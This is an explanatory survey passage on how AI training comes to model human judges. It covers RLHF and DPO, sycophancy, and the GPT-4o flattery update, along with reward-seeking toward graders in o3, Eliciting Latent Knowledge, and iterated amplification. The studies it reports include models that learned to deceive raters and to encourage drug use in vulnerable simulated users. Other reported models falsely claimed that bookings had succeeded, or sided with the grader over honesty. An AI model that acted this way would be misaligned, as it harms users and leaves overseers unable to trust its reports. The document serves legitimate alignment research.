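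Developers could try to correct for this by including raters' beliefs in the formula. With simulated raters whose beliefs were known, the corrected method found the best behavior in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had not. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so developers can learn only an average value for the two cases from raters' choices, however many comparisons they collect. Where no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result, but developers still have to find out what raters believe, which can differ from person to person.

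### Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in people. They trained language models with RLHF on two tasks and asked evaluators to judge the models' answers from before and after training. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes for each question. In the second, a model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The researchers could check every judgment because the questions had answer keys and the programs had extensive tests.

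| Task and training reward | Wrong answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models. In all three settings, evaluators approved of more answers after the models were trained, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators had not become lazier, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on each program from the trained models and wrote slightly more tests. On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

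A later reanalysis weakens this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never received the stories. Neither the language model being trained nor the reward model could identify the right answer, so training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments sounded. The original team's first author replied that human judges in an earlier experiment had not had the full story either, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other aids.

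Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setting with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and reward rose too. They did not repeat the human study, so the finding that evaluators made more mistakes still applies to the original models. But those models were trained under conditions that a careful developer would try to avoid. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

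This criticism applies less to the programming result, which has other problems. The reward was a simple rule instead of a learned reward model: a program succeeded if it passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. After training, wrong programs often passed every test that evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read. However, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the programs, and the length limit may have encouraged dense code.

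Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of simulated approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

### Differences that raters don't notice

Raters can also have all the information and not look at it closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from comparisons that are hard because an important difference is difficult to notice. Both give votes close to 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in quality. Xing instead writes

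log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · (true difference in quality)

where β is how much attention raters pay to the difference that matters in this comparison, and η covers habits such as a liking for familiar formats. If β is unknown, the votes reveal only its product with the difference. A 55–45 split could mean a small difference that everyone examined or a large one that few people noticed. The number of labels needed to find out which answer is better grows with 1/β², so if raters are a tenth as attentive, developers need 100 times as many.

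Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters look closely at B and C, and 73 percent prefer B. They skim the other two pairs, and only 55 percent prefer A in each. If the data contain each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training scores B highest, because B's average share of votes is 59 percent and A's is 55 percent.

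Xing found circular patterns in Chatbot Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise and that no single score per model could reproduce. Uneven attention would cause such patterns, but so would applying different standards to different pairs. In a separate dataset of visual comparisons, people's response times contained information, missing from their choices, about the size of the difference. Developers might therefore learn more from each comparison if they recorded how long raters took.

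### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model as a separate network. It starts from the formula for the best attainable policy under RLHF's drift penalty:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/λ ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for question x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ · log( π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) ) + λ · log Z(x)

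The term with Z(x) would take far too much computation to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a question. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels:

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( λ·log( π(y⁺|x)/ρ(y⁺|x) ) − λ·log( π(y⁻|x)/ρ(y⁻|x) ) )

Developers can now train the policy π directly to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

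In direct preference optimization, the policy itself predicts raters' choices. Suppose λ = 1 and the original model gave answers A and B a probability of 10 percent each. If training changes these to 14 and 6 percent, the method's formula implies that a rater would choose A over B 14/(14 + 6) = 70 percent of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, describes the policy network as representing both the language model and the implicit reward.

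DPO shares the problems of reward models that predict raters' verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize. It used GPT-4's verdicts on the answers to measure quality, and the results fitted Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. Quality still declined after correcting for answer length. Lang and colleagues' analysis of partial observation also applies, because DPO is fitted to the same raters' verdicts as a reward model.

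DPO is also limited because it learns only from answers that raters have already compared, whereas in ordinary RLHF the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that methods like DPO need comparisons covering everything the policy might write, while reinforcement learning with new answers needs them to cover only what the best policy would write. They use this result to explain why reinforcement learning does better when the comparisons lack variety. DPO also leaves developers without a separate reward model, which they could test on its own or use to choose among answers from a different language model.

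### The removal test

DPO has a training signal and a determined solution without a separate reward model, so developers can remove that component. DPO still depends on predicting raters, though, because its training objective consists entirely of fitting their choices.

RLHF needs a source of judgments, but that source doesn't have to be human. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. replaced the human raters with a gold reward model, and the rest of the procedure worked as before. The trained model will be good at whatever the source rewards.

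When Wen and colleagues replaced the verdicts with true correctness, their models became more accurate and less misleading. This was possible because the tasks came with answer keys and tests. For a summary or a piece of advice, the researchers would have had to rely on someone's judgment.

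## What trained systems learn about their judges unasked

A policy can learn to predict raters' judgments just as a reward model does, although nobody designs it to. It can then use this emergent human model to give people answers they will approve of instead of answers that are true or good for them.

### Why approval rewards a model of the judge

Suppose users give a chatbot a thumbs-up whenever it takes their side in a dispute, and half of them are on each side. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, it gets a thumbs-up half of the time. If it guesses each user's side from the wording of the question, and is right 80 percent of the time, it can get a thumbs-up 80 percent of the time by agreeing with them. Because training reinforces whatever earns more thumbs-ups, it favors a chatbot that guesses users' opinions.

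In pretraining, language models learn much of what they need to model their judges, because the next words of a letter or an argument depend on who is writing, what they believe and whom they want to please.

The incentive depends on what the system can find out about its judge. It usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share, such as checking mainly for copying. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in what they type.

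### Reading a user's traits from a network

Researchers look for emergent human models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to look for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. The study used 2,400 to 4,500 conversations per trait, with language models playing the users. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

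*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same traits from the wording of the conversations, without using the network, and did about as well as the probes. Both methods scored 0.98 for age, and for gender the probe scored 0.94 and the wording 0.92. The simulated users' messages revealed these traits, so the probes may have detected little more than the words the network had just read.

Probes do much worse on conversations with real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested them on two datasets in which participants had reported their own details. The probes beat simple guessing in some of the networks' later layers, but their performance was low. Asking the model directly is not a good alternative. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), answers that named no demographic group were usually statements that the model had no access to personal data.

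A probe can show that a network contains information about a user, but evidence that the network uses that information has to come from its behavior.

### Sycophancy and targeted manipulation

Sycophancy is the tendency of a system to agree with users even when they are wrong. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in language models, with some evidence that RLHF contributes. It is unclear how much comes from RLHF and how much from the original training text, which also contains flattery.

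Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model's reward comes from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then repeatedly retrained the model on this feedback, using Kahneman–Tversky optimization.

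In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users reacted badly when told about errors. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and falsely reporting that bookings had gone through. The researchers relied on random variation in the model's answers to find these strategies, so finding them this quickly suggests that the model needed little new knowledge about people.

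Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers varied the share who did. The background notes for these "gameable" users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the rest described independent people. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes did not mention gullibility.

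Ordinary tests can easily miss such behavior. If 2 percent of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 users has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none, and a standard benchmark may contain none. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried remedies with mixed results. Adding safety data, even as 75 percent of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm but improved benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. But in the booking setting, the model trained with this filter stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The model's written reasoning was little help in catching harmful behavior, because the model almost always justified harmful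 answers as good for the user.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the notes gave the model a summary of each user's character, which most real users would not supply. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could build up a similar summary.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case occurred in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

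OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases. This account fits Williams and colleagues' experiments, but it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

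OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it measured whether users liked the answers, which training had already optimized for. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the same reason for wanting independent audits.

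Agreement can also keep users from correcting their mistakes. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models people with confirmation bias, who discount evidence against what they already believe. It proves that such a person can keep choosing an inferior option forever, and a sycophantic system makes this worse by withholding disagreement.

Watching what people do may not reveal a bias. Suppose a remedy works 40 percent of the time, and a user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The remedy seems to the user to work 70 percent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user of a remedy that does work that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that when the bias is fixed, observation alone can never distinguish the two users. For confirmation bias, they show that an observer could detect the bias by deliberately causing a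 run of failures, after which an unbiased user would give up on the remedy and a biased one would not.

### Models of the grader

In much of today's reinforcement learning, the judge is a program, such as a set of tests for code, and models learn about these judges too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define "metagaming" as reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen instead of about the task itself. They found that metagaming increased in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

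A model can act on a belief without stating it in its written reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed a model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behavior. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are swapped. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model is following its beliefs about the grader more than its beliefs about its developers.

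The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

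On coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. These figures come from unfinished versions, not the product OpenAI released.

Højmark and colleagues also review results from other developers. Probes found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 represented training tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from those that were hard to cheat on. When the company's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This intervention is better evidence of a working model of the judge than a probe score, because it shows that the network was using the representation.

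### The human simulator

A system that can predict its judges may learn to answer questions with what they would believe instead of its own conclusions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the picture somehow, but a person watching the footage would see a safe diamond. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the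 reporter on simple cases in which people know the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. They disagree only when the footage fools people, and the training data contain no such cases. If the people labeling the data make mistakes, the simulator does better. With 1,000 questions and 10 wrong labels, a perfect translator would disagree with 10 labels and a perfect simulator with none.

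Christiano, Cotra and Xu tested each remedy by trying to imagine a case in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas. ARC reviewed 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32, according to its *ELK prize results*. Every main family of proposals had a counterexample, though some counterexamples needed more pessimistic assumptions than others.

| Proposed remedy | How a human simulator could survive it |
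|---|---|
| A person tampers with the vault in ways that fool observers, then labels the footage | It simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could devise |
| AI assistants teach the labelers what the system has learned | Some knowledge may cost far more to explain than to learn, so the labelers never catch up |
| Labelers adopt the most predictive model of the world that a search can find | That model may have no concept of a diamond, so they can't use it to label anything |
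| Penalize complicated reporters | Translation gets harder as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not |
| Penalize answers that are inconsistent across similar cases | It works out which answers would look consistent to a person |
| Reward answers that depend on the predictor's state, even when the footage is the same | It uses that state to pick at random among stories that a person would believe |

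Developers could also penalize reporters that wait for the final footage, because the diamond's fate is settled before the camera records it. The penalty can fail if a thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that avoids waiting can then answer "safe" by predicting what people will believe.

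ARC rejected a proposal if it failed in any plausible case, so its counterexamples do not show that real networks become human simulators. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote that it was not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that gives feedback only on behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers can't check its answers about sunshine, which the reports leave out. An honest system and one that predicts how its answers will be evaluated would get the same feedback in training, so the feedback doesn't favor the honest one. The theorem still allows a high chance of success, and it doesn't rule out methods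 that look inside the network or make honest answers easier to learn.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the model of human judges that a system develops in training instead of removing it. Developers train the system under oversight of varying quality and tell it how good the oversight is each time. At deployment, they ask for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The method depends on the system having a sound idea of a judge better than any it met in training, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem suggests that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee that.

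### Can sycophancy be rational?

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that a system with a wrong model of its judges can remain sycophantic even when honesty would earn more approval. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that it earns approval.

In their theory, a system can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The system wrongly assumes that these probabilities add up to 1, so that whatever makes agreement popular must make honesty unpopular. If it agrees a share π of the time, its best estimate of the approval for agreement is

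θ = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5. Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8. A system that always agrees sees 60 percent approval, concludes that honesty would get only 40 percent, and keeps agreeing. A system that is always honest sees 80 percent approval and stays honest. Habits therefore decide the outcome, and here a system that agrees more than 75 percent of the time stays sycophantic. If both probabilities are below 0.5, the system keeps switching, because each choice disappoints it and makes the other look better. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

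Xu and colleagues tested this on models from six families, with 100 combinations of the two probabilities and 50 rounds of feedback per run. The results largely matched the theory, including the habits and the switching. However, the models learned only from feedback in their prompts, without retraining. The theory also depends heavily on assuming that the two probabilities add up to 1. A system that tried both responses and tracked their approval separately would find the better one. If users approve of agreement more than honesty, sycophancy maximizes approval even for a system with a perfect model of them. That simpler explanation seems enough to account for the GPT-4o update, since users in the trial liked it.

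### The removal test

A trained system can keep an emergent model of human judgment even when its designers remove the explicit one. Methods that drop the reward model or the Bradley–Terry formula still train a network that has learned from human writing, and they still reward what people prefer. Replacing human raters with programs reduces the incentive to please people, but the o3 results suggest that the system then learns to produce what the program scores highly.

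Some entrants in ARC's contest proposed removing the emergent model directly by penalizing reporters whose internal workings help predict human behavior. ARC's counterexample was a human simulator scrambled so that it gives the same answers but doesn't help with any other prediction. Developers could not then tell it from an honest reporter.

A more modest step is to limit what a system can learn about the particular person judging it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about its paid annotators, so it can't tailor its answers to one of them, unless the annotators hold the conversations themselves. Without such information, the model still has the general knowledge of people that it learned from human text.

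To remove a system's knowledge of its judges, developers would have to change its training data, for example by using generated virtual worlds, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggested. They thought developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because a human model is worth having only if it is very good. A system trained this way could still learn tasks with clear training signals and definite answers, such as proving theorems. But Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is not obvious how such a system would lead to a good future for people. It also could not replace a chatbot, which has to understand what its users mean.

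## Iterated amplification and HCH: a person's deliberation as the target

Iterated amplification lets a person get help from copies of the system in training, then trains the system to give the answer that the person reaches with this help. The method is meant to let people supervise work that they couldn't judge alone. The training aims at an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

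### A person who can consult copies of themselves

Paul Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. With M for the machine,

M(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put questions to M

HCH is a machine that satisfies this equation. Suppose Hugh must choose between two designs for a city's transit system. He might ask one copy of himself to compare their costs and another to find out whom each design would serve badly. The copy working on costs could ask more copies about construction and maintenance. Hugh then weighs the replies and decides. Christiano thought HCH was the best way so far to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

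As a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, the equation may have many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh always puts the question back to the machine and repeats its reply, every possible answer satisfies the equation. Limiting how many levels deep the questions can go removes this ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom must answer by themselves.

The human model in HCH is idealized. It assumes a perfect imitation of one person, and that this person judges better when they can split a question and hand out the parts. If the second assumption is false, a system that matches HCH perfectly is no better than one that imitates the person working alone.

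### The training loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a training method:

1. A person, H, receives a question and asks a series of subquestions that would help to answer it.
2. The current model, X, answers each subquestion.
3. The person uses the replies to answer the original question.
4. Training adjusts X to give the person's final answer directly, and the loop repeats with the improved X as the helper.

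Write Amplify^H(X) for the person working with copies of X. If training worked perfectly, each round would give

X_(n+1) = Amplify^H(X_n)

X starts by answering at random, so its help is useless in the first round and it learns to answer as the person would alone. Suppose the person always asks four subquestions. After the second round, X matches a person with four helpers, or 5 people in all. The third round brings this to 21 people, the fourth to 85 and the tenth to 349,525. Nobody has to assemble such a team, because each training example takes one person and four answers from X. The finished model doesn't have to work through the tree of subquestions, and may reach the same answers faster.

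Asking a real person about every training example would take too long. Christiano and his co-authors therefore train a second network, H′, to predict which subquestions the person asks and how they combine the replies. H′ then stands in for the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also allows this substitution. H′ is a learned human model, but a fairly narrow one, since it covers only splitting and combining. X also learns to imitate, but it imitates the person together with the helpers.

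Christiano and colleagues contrast amplification with inverse reinforcement learning, which, to handle tasks beyond human ability, would need a model of what people would prefer if they had more time and knowledge. Nobody can observe those preferences. Amplification only has to predict what a person does next. It avoids modeling people's limitations, but it depends on the helpers to overcome them.

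### Five puzzles with a program as the expert

The 2018 experiments involved no human experts. A hand-written program played the part of H and split five kinds of puzzle into easier ones.

| Puzzle | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after many identical shuffles | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by a chain of formulas | Look up its formula and ask for the value of each input | 6,000 |
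| Add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Ask for a point closer to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

To find where a card ends up after 32 shuffles, for example, the program splits the question into where the card is after 16 shuffles and where a card in that position goes after another 16. Repeated halving leads to questions about a single shuffle, whose answers the program can look up. The training therefore included correct facts about single shuffles, but nobody gave X the correct answers to the full questions.

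X learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a network trained on correct answers. That network needed tens of millions of examples, while H′ learned to split the puzzles from thousands of calls to the program. Errors built up with depth. The amplified system needed several subanswers to be right at once, so it was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below.

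The experiments show that the loop can work without people or a score for the finished answer, if something else reliably splits the questions and supplies true answers to the smallest ones. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn to do so in messier cases. Christiano and Amodei, in *Amplifying AI training*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, left human feedback to later versions.

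### Real people with one piece each

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do complex thinking in small, separate pieces. Ought (2020), a research nonprofit, tested it on claims about Roger Ebert's movie reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built a small tree of supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw a single step of a tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

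The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones when it used two levels of argument and the settings that worked best in hindsight. Its accuracy was 69 percent with those settings but only 55 to 59 percent with others, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought couldn't tell whether two levels worked better than one.

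At one of those other settings, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One of the nine claims was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "kids" and "brats", by which the critic meant immature adults. This was clear from details scattered throughout the review, such as one character being a college graduate, but no short quotation could convey it.

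OpenAI tried a related approach on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. People wrote and compared summaries for single steps, checking each only against the passage or summaries it condensed. Having them read whole books instead would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

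Readers gave the best model's summaries of new books 6 out of 7 a little over 5 percent of the time, and 5 out of 7 over 15 percent of the time. On average, the summaries were much worse than those by people who had read the book. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the individual steps, because they accumulated mistakes from every level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that it is an invitation to dance. Wu and his co-authors also worried about mystery novels, in which a detail may seem unimportant until the end. They concluded that splitting up tasks "could be fundamentally limiting".

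People judged the pieces in this study, but a program split up the task, as in 2018, so neither study tested whether people can split hard questions well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, reversed the roles. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the model combined the answers. On the questions where the model was least confident, this improved results by 25 percentage points for reading long texts, 18 for very hard exam questions and 10 for factual searches. It made no difference for detecting deception, and it worsened results by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough, because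 the 191 questions were spread across eight datasets and the participants were not experts.

The deception result arose because, when the question was whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model made subtasks out of the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice. People could answer all of them correctly without considering deception. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), researchers still don't know which tasks can be usefully split, or how to preserve the original aim of the oversight when splitting them.

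For tasks that can't be split into parts, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by expertise. Perhaps no single expert can confirm a diagnosis, for example, but a heart specialist can say that the problem is not the heart. Labels like this, which only rule out an answer, give a weak training signal.

### One mistake among 85 answers

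Suppose a task does split well. A tree with four subquestions per question and three levels below the root has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes, each of them one person's answer. If each answer is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of no error anywhere is

0.99^85 = 0.43

A single error doesn't always make the final answer wrong, since it may concern a detail or look odd enough for someone to notice. But if every answer must be correct, a 99 percent chance of a tree with no errors requires an error rate of about 1 in 8,500 per answer instead of 1 in 100. A larger tree requires an even lower rate.

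Voting could supply this. If three copies answer each question independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls to about 1 in 3,400, and the chance of a faultless tree rises to 97 percent. With five copies, that chance is 99.9 percent. With seven, even the tree of 349,525 answers would have an 89 percent chance of being faultless.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made this work on a very long task. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh copy of a small OpenAI model chose each move, and the system kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. With two possible answers and a 1 percent error rate, a lead of k votes picks the wrong one with probability

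1 / ( 1 + 99^k )

which is about one in a million for k = 3. The system made no mistakes. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The method requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and errors to be mostly independent. Some moves produced more wrong answers than chance would explain. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced these correlated errors, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and fixed the steps in advance, so the result shows that voting can correct errors in carrying out a plan, but not that a system can find a good way to split a problem.

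### When every copy makes the same mistake

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to do harm. A large group of copies of him can probably cope, because two of them are unlikely to have such a day at once. But if a situation affects all the copies in the same way, the group has no unaffected majority.

Even rare errors cause serious problems when all the copies share them. Suppose that every copy gets the same 0.1 percent of questions wrong, and that voting eliminates all other errors. The tree of 85 answers then has a 92 percent chance of containing no errors, but the tree of 349,525 has almost no chance, however many copies vote. HCH seems especially vulnerable because it consists of copies of one person, so if Hugh underestimates maintenance costs, every copy he asks does too.

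The value of extra votes falls quickly as errors become correlated. By a standard formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), N votes with correlation ρ between each pair are worth

N / ( 1 + (N − 1)·ρ )

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred votes are worth about two. Repeated samples from one model converge on its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

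Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions and the best single model on 91 percent, although at least one model was right on 98 percent.

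Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on difficult math problems and found that every model failed on 5.2 percent of them. That was only 17 problems, but it was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also proved that such correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails. For example, suppose three checkers are each wrong half the time. If they are independent, all three are wrong 12.5 percent of the time. Suppose instead that there are four equally likely outcomes: only the first checker is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Any two checkers still look independent, but all three are wrong 25 percent of the time.

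A large tree can also favor persuasive mistakes. If 1 answer in 100,000 is false but very convincing, the tree of 349,525 answers would contain about three or four of them. People pass upward what convinces them, so these answers may travel further than true but less convincing ones. Christiano and colleagues expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than a human organization because they have no office politics or conflicting interests. This removes one cause of bad decisions, but well-meaning colleagues can still pass on a convincing mistake.

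### Combining evidence that isn't independent

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a problem that remains even when every piece of the work is correct. In its example, ten research papers each give some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they can all be misleading at once.

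Suppose the system is as likely to be scheming as not before anyone runs the ten experiments. An honest system passes every experiment, and a scheming one passes each with a probability of one half. If the results are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or 0.1 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes everything. The chance that a scheming system passes all ten is then

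0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 = 0.101

and the probability of scheming after ten passes is 0.101 / 1.101, or 9 percent. A hundred more experiments based on the same theory would barely change this figure.

In a tree, ten copies of Hugh could each assess one experiment correctly, and the Hugh at the top could still reach 0.1 percent by treating their reports as independent. He could ask another copy whether the experiments share a weakness, but that copy would have to understand all ten, which splitting the question was meant to avoid. Comparing the experiments two at a time might not be enough because, as with the three checkers, a group of results can depend on each other even when no pair does.

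The AISI paper suggests borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, but someone still has to draw the diagrams correctly. Asking an AI system to pick a few key papers would leave fewer dependencies to track, but people would then have to trust its choice. The paper concludes that existing proposals for splitting up supervision, including amplification, don't yet solve this problem.

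### Replacing the person

If we remove the person from the training loop, X trains to match its own answers, which any model already does perfectly. The same problem arises if Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him. The loop therefore needs something that adds to X's replies, but a program can do this, as the 2018 experiments showed. H′, the model of the person, is also replaceable, since developers could consult the real person every time if that were practical.

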